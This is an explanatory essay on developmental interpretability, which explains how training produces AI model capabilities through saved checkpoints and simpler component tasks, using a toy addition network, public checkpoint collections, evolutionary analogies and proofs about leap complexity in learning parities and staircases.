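# Explaining an AI capability through the intermediate stages of its training

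## Two ways to ask why a model can do something

A developmental explanation accounts for an AI model's capability by describing how training produced it. A capability is something a model can do reliably on a defined set of tasks, such as adding two numbers or translating a sentence. Engineers do not program these abilities in, but write a training procedure that automatically adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output improves. People specify how a model learns but not what it learns, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it. Interpretability, the field that studies what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does, has mostly examined finished models. Developmental explanations examine what came before, using either copies of the model saved during training or simpler tasks on which the capability seems to depend.

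### What training does

Suppose that a small neural network is trained to complete lines such as "47+38=085", where both numbers run from 00 to 99 and the answer always has three digits. There are 10,000 such problems. The network takes the start of a line as input and returns a probability for each of the twelve characters that could come next (the ten digits, the plus sign and the equals sign). It computes these probabilities through a long chain of arithmetic that uses a large set of stored numbers, the *weights*. Two networks of the same design differ only in their weights, even if one can add and the other cannot. At the start of training, the weights are random.

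*Loss* is the number that training reduces, and it measures the model's error on its data. For one character it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the character that really came next. Averaged over the N answer digits in the data, this is

L(w) = −(1/N) Σ ln p(correct digit),

where w stands for all the weights together. An untrained adder that spreads its guesses evenly over twelve characters has a loss of ln 12, about 2.48. If it gave every correct digit a probability of 0.9, the loss would be about 0.11. Large language models use the same measure. Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, describes it as the model's surprise at the next token (a word or a piece of a word), averaged over many contexts, and he points out that such an average can hide several kinds of learning that happen at different times.

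*Gradient descent* is training by many small weight changes, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest near the present weights. Software works out, for every weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient, written ∇L(w), and the update is

new w = old w − η ∇L(old w),

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses only a sample of the data, and common versions of the method also keep a running record of earlier gradients to scale each weight's change. The steps are tiny and there are a great many of them. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *LLM360*, trained a language model named Amber on 1.26 trillion tokens with a learning rate that fell from 0.0003 to 0.00003.

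A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at one moment of training. Engineers already save checkpoints so that they can restart a long run if it fails. Each checkpoint is a complete working model, so researchers can run any test on it that they can run on the final model. If the checkpoint also includes the running record of gradients, they can resume training from that point, with or without a change.

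Most language models go through more than one kind of training, and a model would learn addition differently in each. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of general text, which contains only occasional sums. *Fine-tuning* continues training from the pretrained weights on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as several thousand worked sums. In *reinforcement learning*, the model generates its own attempts rather than copying given text. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the updates make high-scoring ones more probable. If the scorer only marks answers right or wrong, a model that never adds correctly would learn nothing useful from the scores.

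*Olmo 3*, a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025, shows how these kinds of training fit together. The base model is pretrained on broad text, then "midtrained" on harder material, then trained on long documents. To produce the version for step-by-step reasoning, the base model is fine-tuned on worked examples, then trained on preferences between answers, and finally trained with reinforcement learning. A separate branch goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. A capability of the reasoning model could therefore come from any of six stages.

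### What the model computes, and why training led there

Someone who asks why the trained adder can add may want to know what happens inside it when it processes "47+38=". The network might use something close to a table with one entry per problem, or it might work column by column, adding the units and carrying to the tens when needed. Both methods give the same answers on problems the table covers, so a researcher has to look inside the network or test it on problems left out of training to tell which one it uses.

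*Mechanistic interpretability* studies a model's internal computations, often in terms of features and circuits. A *feature* is a pattern in the model's internal activity that represents something in the input, such as the fact that the units digits of two numbers being added sum to ten or more. A *circuit* is a set of connected parts of the model that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as detecting that carry and adding it to the tens column.

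The same person may instead want to know why training produced a column-adding network when a table would have solved every problem in the data. That question is about how the run unfolded and what influenced it: the examples, their order, the size of the network and the starting weights. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, distinguishes mechanistic research, which examines the final weights and activity to explain how the model computes its output, from developmental research, which examines checkpoints over time to explain how the learned algorithms emerge and change. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw the same line between "what computations does this model perform?" and "why did these computations develop?"

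A complete answer to the first question can leave the second open. If a researcher mapped the adder's whole circuit and confirmed that it adds by columns, the map might still not show which of several possible training histories produced the circuit. The network may have memorised its training problems first, then developed the column method and stopped using the memorised answers. Or it may have learned to solve the 5,500 problems in which the units produce no carry before the 4,500 in which they do.

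Knowing how the capability developed during training does not settle how the network detects a carry, either. The researcher may have tested every checkpoint and found that accuracy reached 99 per cent at step 2,000 on problems without a carry and at step 6,000 on the others. The network might add the two units digits and compare the result with nine, or it might have stored the 45 pairs of digits, out of 100, that sum to ten or more. Both methods fit the same scores.

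Naomi Saphra, who studies the training of language models, described an example from image classifiers in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*. Some neurons in these networks respond strongly to a single class of picture, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training, although someone inspecting the trained network would probably think its predictions needed them. Inspecting the finished network correctly showed what the neurons responded to, but it could not explain why they were there.

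The question about training is also ambiguous, because it can concern one particular run or the procedure in general. A *random seed* is the number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, and a different seed gives a different final model. Perhaps the adder stores its 45 carry pairs only because of its seed, while nearly every network trained the same way adds by columns in some form. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) makes this distinction for BERT, an early language model that fills in hidden words. An experiment on one released copy supports conclusions about that copy, but conclusions about the procedure require several runs. The same ambiguity arises when researchers look for the training examples responsible for a behaviour. Some methods estimate what would happen if one reshuffled the data and trained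 again, while others hold the actual run fixed. The two approaches can lead to different examples because data seen late in a run has more influence.

### Stages in time and stages in difficulty

An *intermediate* is a stage offered as a step towards a capability. Researchers use two kinds. The first is a checkpoint, such as the adder at step 2,000, which is a stage in time and is available to anyone who saved the weights. The second is a *component task*, a simpler task that a harder one was built from or is thought to depend on. For example, adding single digits and adding without a carry are both components of adding two-digit numbers. Component tasks are stages in difficulty, and a person can list them by analyzing the harder task before training anything.

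The two series need not run in parallel, with easier tasks appearing at earlier checkpoints. Gradient descent lowers the loss on the training data, which may contain some problems far more often than others. If "99+01" appeared thousands of times in the training set and "12+31" hardly ever, a network might get the first right long before the second, although the first needs two carries and the second none. The scores on both kinds of problem might also rise together. And a network can contain a component without ever being able to perform the corresponding task. The column-adder detects carries, but it was trained only on lines of sums and could not answer a question about whether 7 and 8 produce a carry.

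Early checkpoints can be equally hard to match with a task. Suppose an adder has learned only which characters can appear in each place of the answer. The first digit is 0 or 1, about half the time each, and the second and third are equally likely to be any digit. The loss of this checkpoint is (ln 2 + ln 10 + ln 10)/3, or about 1.77, down from 2.48, which is a large improvement by the measure that training uses. Yet if the network draws its digits from these probabilities, it is guessing blindly among the possible digits and answers only one problem in 200 correctly. The network has passed through a definite stage, but it would be wrong to call that stage "addition without carrying" or "addition of small numbers".

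Real language models have stages of this sort. Trott describes a 2024 study in which Tyler Chang and co-authors compared models of about 124 million parameters (weights) with simple predictors that only count short sequences of words. Around step 1,000, the models most resembled a predictor that ignores context and uses only how common each word is. Later they most resembled predictors based on pairs of words, and then ones based on triples and longer sequences. A checkpoint that gives "the" a high probability and "zoologist" a low one in every context is a well-defined stage of training, but few people would call that behaviour a component of a skill.

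A later checkpoint also doesn't always do better on a given test. Liu and colleagues ran four standard benchmarks on all 360 checkpoints of Amber. Scores rose throughout training on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, and on ARC, a set of school science questions. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the score fell early in training before it rose. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, it seemed to drift down over training. The early dip on MMLU may be little more than noise around the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, but a decline across a whole run is harder to attribute to noise.

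### Which checkpoints are public

Companies that train the largest models seldom release intermediate checkpoints, and outsiders even more rarely see multiple training runs of a large model, as Saphra told Quanta Magazine. Research on how language models change during training therefore relies on a few open collections of checkpoints.

| Collection | Models | Checkpoints | Distance between them |
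|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs (2021) | 25 runs of BERT-Base | 28 during training for each of five runs | 20,000 steps up to step 200,000, then 100,000 steps |
| Pythia (2023) | 16 models, 70 million to 12 billion parameters | 154 per model | steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on to 512, then every 1,000 steps (2.1 billion tokens) |
| LLM360 (2023) | Amber and CrystalCoder, 7 billion parameters each | 360 and 143 | about 3.5 billion tokens for Amber; about 10 billion on average for CrystalCoder |
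| OLMo 2 7B | 7 billion parameters | pretraining and later stages | mostly 1,000 steps in pretraining, with gaps |
| Olmo 3 (2025) | 7 and 32 billion parameters | every stage of training | about 4 billion tokens in the pretraining of the 7B model |

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built the *Pythia* collection for this kind of research. It includes models of eight sizes, each in two versions, one trained on a public text collection called the Pile and the other on the Pile with near-duplicates removed. Within each version, all sizes were trained on the same text in the same order, and researchers can reconstruct exactly which text came before any checkpoint. MultiBERTs is older and its models are small, but its 25 runs differ in starting weights and data order, so researchers can study the training procedure as well as a single model. The LLM360 project later added a much larger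 model, with 65 billion parameters, described in *LLM360 K2* (2025).

The Ai2 models are closer to current practice, but their checkpoint records need some care. A user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face checked the list for OLMo 2 7B and found most checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, with several missing and a few at odd intervals. For the smaller OLMo 2 1B, the original run left only a handful of early checkpoints, about 10,000 steps or 21 billion tokens apart. Ai2 later started again from the same initial weights and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps up to step 37,000. According to the model card, Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, the second run is not identical to the first because training on this scale does not repeat exactly. A researcher who inserts the new checkpoints between the old ones is therefore combining two different runs.

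Olmo 3 checkpoint labels identify the training stage. Ai2's *Olmo 3 1025 7B* uses "stage1" for pretraining, "stage2" for midtraining and "stage3" for training on long documents. Token counts are safer than step numbers for comparing checkpoints across model sizes. According to *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), the 7B model had seen about 8.4 billion tokens at step 2,000, and the 32B model had seen as many at step 1,000.

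The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely a change can be dated. Trott reports that the models he tested began to separate the senses of ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", rather sharply at around step 1,000, or some 2 billion tokens. Pythia has eleven checkpoints before that step. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) puts the spacing in Olmo 3 7B at roughly 4 billion tokens, so a change at the same point would fall between the random starting weights and the first checkpoint after them. Apertus-8B, an open model from the Swiss AI project, has checkpoints about 210 billion tokens apart, so its earliest learning can't be traced.

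Researchers also tend to test only some of the checkpoints, since each takes as much work to examine as a finished model. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 of Pythia's 154. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), which compares models from Pythia, LLM360 and both OLMo generations, samples about 20 from each, all from within the first trillion tokens of training.

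## What a series of intermediates must show to be an explanation

A list of the stages a model went through, drawn from its saved checkpoints, may not explain the capability it ends up with. Biologists have argued since Darwin about the difference between a history and an explanation, and researchers who want to explain models through their training have borrowed from that debate.

### The case for studying training

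Naomi Saphra argued in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) that interpretability research relies too much on finished models. Her title refers to methods that ignore how a model developed. She writes that Europeans believed for centuries that a bird felt honoured to feed a cuckoo that hatched in its nest. Without knowing the cuckoo's evolutionary history, they would have struggled to see that the bird was being tricked. An explanation of a finished model can likewise be satisfying but wrong.

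She lists several ways in which a finished network can mislead. Like the human tailbone, a feature may be vestigial, having been useful early in training but not now. It may have been a precondition for something else, as light sensing is for a complex eye. It may have weakened because it competed with another feature, or it may be a side effect that never influenced the output. If a researcher finds 300 stored answers inside a network that adds by columns, they could be part of its method or remnants of an earlier stage. Biderman and colleagues cite work that found the class-selective neurons in image classifiers to be a remnant of early training.

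In Saphra's own research, checkpoints helped decide between two explanations. She and her co-authors fine-tuned text classifiers with different random seeds and found that the resulting models fell into clusters that handled new kinds of text differently. They suspected that runs had become trapped in separate regions of low loss, but one cluster might have been an earlier stage that slower runs had not yet left. The checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more strongly connected to it as training continued. This supports trapping, although some models did move to the better cluster.

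Biderman and colleagues, including Saphra, extend the argument to AI research as a whole and propose three abilities as signs of progress. Researchers should be able to predict a model's properties before its training ends, and ideally before it begins. They should also be able to intervene when a run is going wrong, and eventually to design training that reliably produces the properties they want. The paper gives Darwin as an example of good prediction. In 1862 he examined an orchid with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimetres long and inferred that Madagascar must have a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar. The moth was discovered more than four decades later. AI research has few predictions of that kind, apart from forecasts of the final pretraining loss.

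Biderman and colleagues call these abilities necessary but not sufficient for understanding. Someone could predict a score by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a good training procedure by trying thousands, without knowing why either worked. A curve fitted to fifty earlier adders might predict the step at which carrying appears without showing what the network needed in order to learn it.

Biderman and colleagues also answer four opposing views. Many engineers consider testing and repairs after training sufficient, since systems keep improving. Biderman and colleagues reply that success at one scale gives limited guidance about the next. Sceptics think neural networks are too complex, or training too random, for theory. The reply is that training has known regularities, and that sciences such as thermodynamics treat random processes statistically. Others expect AI systems to automate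 research and do not mind if people cannot follow the results. Biderman and colleagues think this view confuses optimisation with understanding. Some safety researchers want to reduce harm now with whatever works after training. Biderman and colleagues accept that such measures are often necessary, but blame reliance on them for recurring failures such as jailbreaks, in which users get round a model's safeguards. Establishing that causal claim would require a comparison with differently trained models.

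These disputes are about whether a science of training is possible or worth the effort. A more direct objection is that a researcher could explain a finished mechanism completely without its history.

An older argument also favours the training procedure over the trained network, but it doesn't use intermediate stages. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They link understanding to compression. Three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, although the game can unfold in 255,168 ways. Nobody has found such a short list for Go. Most of the information in an object recogniser's weights comes from particular facts about the world, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil, so the weights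 may have no short description. The objective, architecture and learning rule can be described briefly, and people who know them can modify them and build something new.

For the adder, that would mean explaining its ability by the loss formula, the network design and the update rule. Yet the same three ingredients might produce different methods of carrying under different seeds. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020), a primer that likens this style of explanation to an evolutionary one, acknowledges that the link from the ingredients to the solution is typically not rigorous. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect a mathematical "learning mechanics" to supply more of that link. They note that the update equation is explicit and that researchers can record every weight. But the interactions are so complex that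 a researcher can have all the ingredients and every checkpoint and still lack an explanation.

### Darwin's test

In *On the Origin of Species*, Charles Darwin wrote that a complex organ "which could not possibly have been formed by numerous, successive, slight modifications" would refute his theory. For the eye, he required gradations between a simple eye and a complex one, each useful to its possessor, and slight variations that offspring could inherit.

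Darwin could not show the actual series. He wrote that one ought to look only at an organ's direct ancestors, but that this is scarcely ever possible (Darwin Online). He turned instead to other species, with one series starting from an optic nerve merely coated with pigment (Darwin Online). His summary of the argument accepts gradations that exist or "could have existed", so possible intermediates are enough (*On the Origin of Species*, Friends of Darwin online text).

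Researchers with checkpoints have what Darwin lacked, the direct ancestors of the finished model in order. But his test tells them very little, because a network trained by gradient descent cannot fail it. After T steps the weights are

w(T) = w(0) − η [∇L(w(0)) + ∇L(w(1)) + … + ∇L(w(T−1))],

whatever the network has learned. A column-adder has such a series, and so does a network that has memorised a table of wrong answers. One can even invent a series. The weights (1 − t)·w(start) + t·w(final), with t rising from 0 to 1 in steps as small as one likes, lead smoothly from the random starting weights to the trained adder, and no training run need ever have followed that path. So the existence of closely spaced intermediates explains nothing by itself.

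Saphra grants that gradient descent is not literally evolution. Natural selection acts on a varied population, while gradient descent calculates a direction and changes one model. It usually changes many weights at once, so a change that would be useless alone can help in combination with others. Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, apply the evolutionary comparison to the research field instead. Published algorithms vary, inherit traits from earlier papers and survive unequally. In their scheme, training is the development of an individual, which turns a written algorithm into a working model. A series of checkpoints would then resemble the growth of an embryo more than a fossil record.

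Training does resemble natural selection in one respect. Natural selection cannot favor a harmful trait because it will be useful later, as Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) explain in *Sex and Death*. Likewise, the gradient depends only on the slopes at the present weights. The bones of the mammalian ear were once jaw bones, and their later use in hearing cannot explain why they first formed. If an early stage of training later turns out to be useful for carrying, that usefulness cannot explain why the stage arose.

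### What the series needs besides existing

To explain a capability through a sequence of checkpoints, a researcher needs evidence that training favoured each stage, that the next stage used it, and that the outcome would have differed without it. For example, the adder learned problems without a carry by step 2,000 and problems with one by step 6,000, but this order alone does not show that it learned to carry by building on simple column sums.

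A short calculation supports the claim that training favoured column sums. If the network gives all ten digits equal probability for the middle digit of the answer, its loss on that digit is ln 10, or about 2.30. Once it can add the two tens digits but cannot yet compute the carry from the units, the middle digit has two possible values, with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. If the network assigns those probabilities, its loss on the digit is about 0.69. A lower loss at that stage does not guarantee that the loss falls steadily on the way there, but a drop this large is a plausible reason for the stage.

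The accuracy scores can't show whether the network uses its column sums to carry. It might add one to the existing tens sum, or it might build a separate route for problems with a carry and keep using the old one for the rest. A researcher could take a checkpoint from after step 6,000 and switch off the parts that compute column sums. If carrying depends on them, the network should fail on problems with a carry too.

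To find out whether the outcome depended on the stage, a researcher has to change the training run. One test would reset the column-sum parts to random values at step 2,000 and hold them there. If the network still learned to carry by step 6,000, it did not need those parts. If it learned later or not at all, the researcher would want another run that froze an equal number of other weights, to see how much of the delay came from the damage alone. Leaving out the problems without a carry would be a poor test, because the network could then always add one to the tens without detecting whether there was a carry.

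Even a clean result from one training run may not apply to others, because several routes may lead to the same capability. *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) describes *Cerion*, a genus of West Indian land snails that almost always develop white, thick, squat shells on rocky, windy coasts. They have at least two developmental pathways to whiteness, two to thickness and three to squatness, and all twelve combinations occur. One pathway can explain how a particular population got its shells even though another would have produced them too. Similarly, column sums could really cause carrying in one run, while other runs reach the same accuracy without them. The history would then explain how that network learned to carry, but not why networks trained this way learn to carry.

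### Possible and actual histories

Philosophers distinguish an account of how something could have come about from an account of how it actually did. William Dray introduced "how-possibly" explanation in 1957 for cases in which an event seems impossible and the explanation has to rebut that impression, as Pearson (2018), in *How-Possibly Explanation in Biology*, recounts. Robert Brandon later treated such accounts in evolutionary biology as incomplete, because they lack some of the evidence for what really happened. A complete account of an adaptation would need five kinds:

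- evidence that selection acted on the trait
- an ecological explanation of that selection
- evidence that organisms inherit the trait
- information about the structure of the population
- evidence of which form of the trait came first.

These requirements have rough counterparts in training. Checkpoints show which stage came first and whether it persisted, but not why the data and the loss favoured it, and a single run does not show the variety across seeds. A checkpoint study therefore records the order of the stages, but its explanation of why one led to the next may still be only a possibility. A researcher who has only a list of component tasks drawn up before training is also guessing at the order.

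A possible history can answer a question completely. Pearson defends Dray on this point and describes a similar view from Patrick Forber, who holds that an abstract model can fully show that an outcome is consistent with given conditions. If someone doubts that gradient descent could reach column addition, one route shown to work removes the doubt, though it doesn't establish that a particular adder took that route.

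Critics call a plausible history a just-so story when people accept it without testing it against alternatives. Saphra makes this criticism of explanations of finished models. Gould and Lewontin had made much the same criticism of evolutionary histories, so an explanation can have this flaw even if it traces change over time. They complained that biologists divide an organism into traits, propose an advantage for each and stop once the proposal is consistent with natural selection, although "plausible stories can always be told".

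In their example, a biologist named Barash placed a stuffed male bluebird near two nests while the resident males were away. He did this three times at ten-day intervals, once before egg-laying and twice after. Before egg-laying, the returning males were aggressive towards the model and, less strongly, towards their own mates. They were much less aggressive afterwards. Barash concluded that males guard against rivals while their paternity is at stake. But the males might simply have recognised the same dummy. Barash could have tested this by showing it for the first time after egg-laying, but he did not. Other researchers repeated the work with a related species, found no such aggression towards mates, and proposed a new adaptive story to cover both results.

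A reader could make the same mistake with the adder's history. The network may have learned sums without a carry first because they are simpler or because they make up 55 per cent of the data, and both explanations fit the scores. A researcher could train another adder on data in which only 20 per cent of the sums lack a carry and see whether the order changes.

A prediction made in advance gives a developmental account a chance to fail. The Pythia researchers predicted that language models would be more likely to memorise text seen late in training. Biderman and colleagues report that the team's first experiments found no effect of training order, but that later studies with better methods did. The later studies retested the original prediction, so they did not simply rescue a failed account, as a critic might suspect. The bluebird researchers, by contrast, replaced one explanation with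 another.

### Does every stage have to lower the loss?

A fall in the loss can be a sign that training favoured a stage, but stages on the way to a capability don't always lower the loss. Requiring that they do would be the counterpart of Darwin's requirement that each gradation be useful. The requirement is nearly met for a very small step of gradient descent, since the loss changes by about −η‖∇L‖², which is never positive. Real training departs from it in several ways.

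Large steps can overshoot. Suppose the loss in one direction is a simple valley, L = λx²/2, where λ is the curvature. With learning rate η, one update moves x to (1 − ηλ)x. If ηλ is greater than 2, the new point is on the other side of the valley and higher up. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is a curvature of 20. At a curvature of 21, each step multiplies x by −1.1 and the loss by 1.21.

Much of deep-network training takes place around this limit, at the "edge of stability", according to *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026). The weights oscillate there but do not diverge as they would in the simple valley. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) separates the loss into a part that follows the time-averaged path of the weights and a part due to the oscillations. The loss along the averaged path falls steadily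 even while the measured loss goes up and down. The 2026 paper derives this smooth path as a formal limit of gradient descent for losses of the form g + εh, as ε approaches zero. So for gradient descent on the full data, the assumption can hold along a smoothed path even though it fails from step to step, and a small rise in loss between neighbouring checkpoints may mean nothing.

Noise makes training less regular, because each update usually relies on a sample of the data. *LCA* (2019) divides every change in the loss among the individual weights. Each weight's share is roughly the slope of the loss with respect to that weight multiplied by the change in the weight. At any given step, only slightly more than half of the weights helped reduce the loss, and some entire layers moved in a direction that increased it on average. A falling loss therefore does not show that a particular circuit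 was improving the model at the time.

Weight decay, a common addition to training, shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

new w = (1 − ηδ) old w − η ∇L(old w),

where δ sets its strength. This is the same as gradient descent on L(w) + (δ/2)‖w‖², so training can accept a slightly higher loss on the data in exchange for smaller weights. If an adder has both a memorised table and a column method, weight decay may favour removing the table even when its removal improves no answers.

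Side effects break the assumption even when the total loss falls. Suppose an update lowers the loss by 0.10 on the 5,500 problems without a carry and raises it by 0.05 on the other 4,500. The average loss falls by about 0.03, but the network gets worse at carrying. Parts can also form as by-products. Gould and Lewontin compare such traits to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering triangular spaces that must appear when builders set a dome on rounded arches. Artists filled these spaces with mosaics, but the builders did not create them for that purpose.

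A by-product can be an essential intermediate if later training uses it, so requiring that training favoured every stage is too strict. A sound account can include a stage that did not lower the loss, provided it explains how the stage arose, for example through weight decay or as a by-product of another change, and shows that later stages depended on it.

### Kinds of evidence

Saphra returned to the problem in *The Parable of the Prinia’s Egg*, which sorts evidence along two lines. It can be observational, correlational or causal, and it can come from a finished model or from its development. For a feature in the adder that detects a carry, the combinations would look like this:

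| Evidence | Finished model | Development |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | The feature is active when the units digits sum to ten or more | The feature appears shortly before accuracy on carrying rises |
| Correlational | Across many seeds, adders with a clearer feature make fewer carrying errors | Across many runs, those that form the feature earlier learn to carry earlier |
| Causal | Disabling the feature in the trained adder spoils its carrying | Preventing the feature from forming delays or stops the learning of carrying |

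The prinia is an African bird whose eggs have markings unique to each female. European scientists, relying on observation alone, thought the markings were camouflage. The rival view was that they help the bird recognise eggs laid in its nest by the parasitic cuckoo finch. Correlational evidence supports this view, since the parasites' favoured hosts have more individually distinctive markings than other nesting birds. Nesting birds also have more elaborate eggs on continents where brood parasites have a longer history, which Saphra counts as developmental observation. But birds on different continents belong to separate lineages, so this comparison is closer to Darwin's use of other species than to comparing checkpoints from one training run. For developmental causal evidence, she cites a natural experiment in which host species spread to islands without parasites and gradually lost their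 intricate markings.

Experiments on a finished model can mislead in either direction. Removing a vestigial part may do damage because the part has become entangled with the rest of the network, even though the model no longer uses it for its original purpose. Removing another part may do no damage even though the model could not have reached its final state without it, much as webbing for gliding may precede wings. Saphra studied attention patterns that follow grammar in BERT, and altered training runs revealed a dependence that a comparison of 25 finished models had missed.

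The developmental causal evidence in the table bears most directly on whether a stage mattered, but it can be misread. Preventing a feature from forming may disturb other parts of the network, which could itself delay carrying. Checkpoints from unaltered runs help because they show whether the feature came before carrying.

### Explaining a mechanism without its history

Some explanations don't require checkpoints from training. For example, a researcher has explained how the adder network adds if they can trace every step of its calculation, predict its mistakes on new problems, and change its answers in the expected way by altering the carry feature.

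Saphra accepts part of this in her essay for The Gradient. She says that analyzing a finished model can establish simple claims, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property or that some information remains accessible inside the model. She also says that observing training cannot settle every question, because causal claims require interventions. Biologists who study antibiotic resistance, for example, deliberately expose bacteria to antibiotics instead of waiting for a natural experiment. She recommends only that researchers apply the same analysis to several earlier checkpoints and see whether the interpretation still makes sense.

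As an example of claims that need no history, she notes that even ancient people could see what many organs were for: "eyes see, hearts pump blood, and brains are refrigerators". The last item is a joke about how wrong people can be about a function that seems obvious. But physicians had linked the brain to sensation and movement many centuries before Darwin, by studying injuries and experimenting on living animals.

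## Proofs about when learning needs simpler steps

Nobody can yet calculate, before training an adder, whether it will need column sums to learn to carry. Researchers can calculate something close to this for some much simpler functions. The algebra of these functions determines their parts, so there is no dispute about what counts as a simpler step. In some cases, researchers have proved how long training takes with and without the simpler parts.

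### Parities and staircases

Suppose each input is a list of d numbers, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The correct answer depends on only a few of these numbers, called z1, z2, z3 and so on, and nothing in the data marks which ones they are. A *monomial* is a product of some of these few, such as z1z2z3. On inputs of ±1 a monomial is also a *parity*, because it equals −1 when an odd number of its variables are −1, and +1 otherwise. Every function of such inputs can be written as a sum of monomials with fixed coefficients in exactly one way. The list of monomials therefore doesn't depend on who draws it up, whereas a list of component tasks for addition partly does.

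Any two different monomials are uncorrelated. For example, multiplying z1z2z3z4 by z1z2z3 gives z4, because the squares all equal 1, and z4 is +1 as often as −1. So a network that has found three of the four variables and outputs their product is right exactly half the time. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that a learner can't use its accuracy to find out which of its guesses are correct until it has the whole set. With 100 inputs, there are about 3.9 million possible sets of four. Thirty random examples would almost always rule out every set but the right one, so the difficulty is in the search, not a shortage of data.

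The function

h = z1 + z1z2 + z1z2z3 + z1z2z3z4

uses the same four variables but is far easier to learn. Because monomials are uncorrelated, a network's mean squared error is the sum of the squared differences between its coefficients and the right ones. A network that always outputs zero has an error of 4. It lowers this to 3 by learning z1, to 2 by adding z1z2, and so on. If the target is z1z2z3z4 alone, a network that outputs zero has an error of 1, and one that outputs z1z2z3 has an error of 2. In h every gradation is useful, as Darwin required of the eye. In the single product, three of the four variables are worse than none.

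Functions like h are *staircases*. The original 2021 definition, restated in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026), requires every monomial of two or more variables to contain another of the function's monomials with exactly one variable fewer. A later version, the merged staircase, lets a monomial build on all the earlier ones together. For example, z1 + z2 + z1z2z3 is a merged staircase but doesn't meet the original definition, because z1z2z3 contains no two-variable monomial of the function.

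### Leap complexity

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended the idea to steps of any size. Put the monomials of a function in some order, and for each one count the variables that have not appeared in an earlier one. The largest count is the hardest jump in that order. The *leap* is the hardest jump in the best possible order:

Leap(h) = min over orders of max over i of |S_i \ (S_1 ∪ … ∪ S_(i−1))|,

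where S_i is the set of variables in the i-th monomial and the bars count its new members.

The function z1 + z1z2z3 + z2z3z4z5z6z7 has a leap of 4. In the order written, its terms add one, two and four new variables, and no other order lowers that maximum. Without the middle term the leap is 6, because all six variables in the long product are then new. The middle term lowers the leap even though the long product contains only two of its three variables.

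Abbe and colleagues' main claim is that a network trained on a fresh random example at each step needs about d^max(k−1, 1) steps to learn a function of leap k. The table gives the number of steps for d = 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Target | Leap | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| z1z2z3z4 | 4 | 10^6 |
| z1 + z1z2 + z1z2z3 + z1z2z3z4 | 1 | 10^2 |
| z1z2…z8 | 8 | 10^14 |
| z1z2z3z4 + z1z2…z8 | 4 | 10^6 |
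| the full staircase from z1 to z1z2…z8 | 1 | 10^2 |

At a million steps per second, learning the product of eight variables would take about three years, while learning its sum with the four-variable product would take about one second. The sum is a different target, but a network still has to use all eight variables to fit it. Adding terms makes little difference unless they shorten the hardest jump, because that jump takes up most of the training time. By the formula, a jump of two takes no longer than a jump of one.

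The simpler terms help only a learner that changes its own features. *Kernel methods* fit coefficients to a fixed set of features, and the number of examples or features they need depends on the longest product in the target, regardless of its other terms. They would need on the order of 10^16 examples, or as many features, for each of the three eight-variable targets in the table.

Abbe and colleagues also trained a network of 300 hidden neurons on the sum of z1 and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 variables, with d = 100. These terms add one, four, four and five new variables. The network learned them in that order, over roughly d, d^3, d^3 and d^4 steps, and the test error plateaued before each drop.

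### Why one variable leads to the next

A hidden neuron multiplies each input by its own weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a fixed curve. Abbe and colleagues analyze a starting condition in which every weight has a size of 1/√d, or 0.1 when d = 100. If the target is a product of k variables, the average slope of the loss with respect to the weight on one of them is roughly the product of the neuron's weights on the other k − 1. When d = 100, the slope is about 1 for the target z1, but only about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 for z1z2z3z4. The slope for weights on irrelevant variables is smaller still, by a factor of about d.

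Each step uses a single example, so its slope contains random noise of about size 1. Averaging over N steps reduces the noise to around 1/√N, so detecting a slope of 0.001 takes about a million steps, which is d^3. For a single product of eight, the slope is 0.1^7, or 10^−7, so detecting it takes about 10^14 steps.

If z1z2z3z4 is added to the target, the weights on the first four variables grow to around 1 after about a million steps. The slope for z5 in the long product is then about 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001 instead of 10^−7, and another million steps are enough. In a full staircase, each new variable has a slope of about 1 by the time its turn comes. The weights produced by the earlier terms therefore multiply the signal for the next variable. A list of checkpoint scores for the adder could not establish this kind of dependence.

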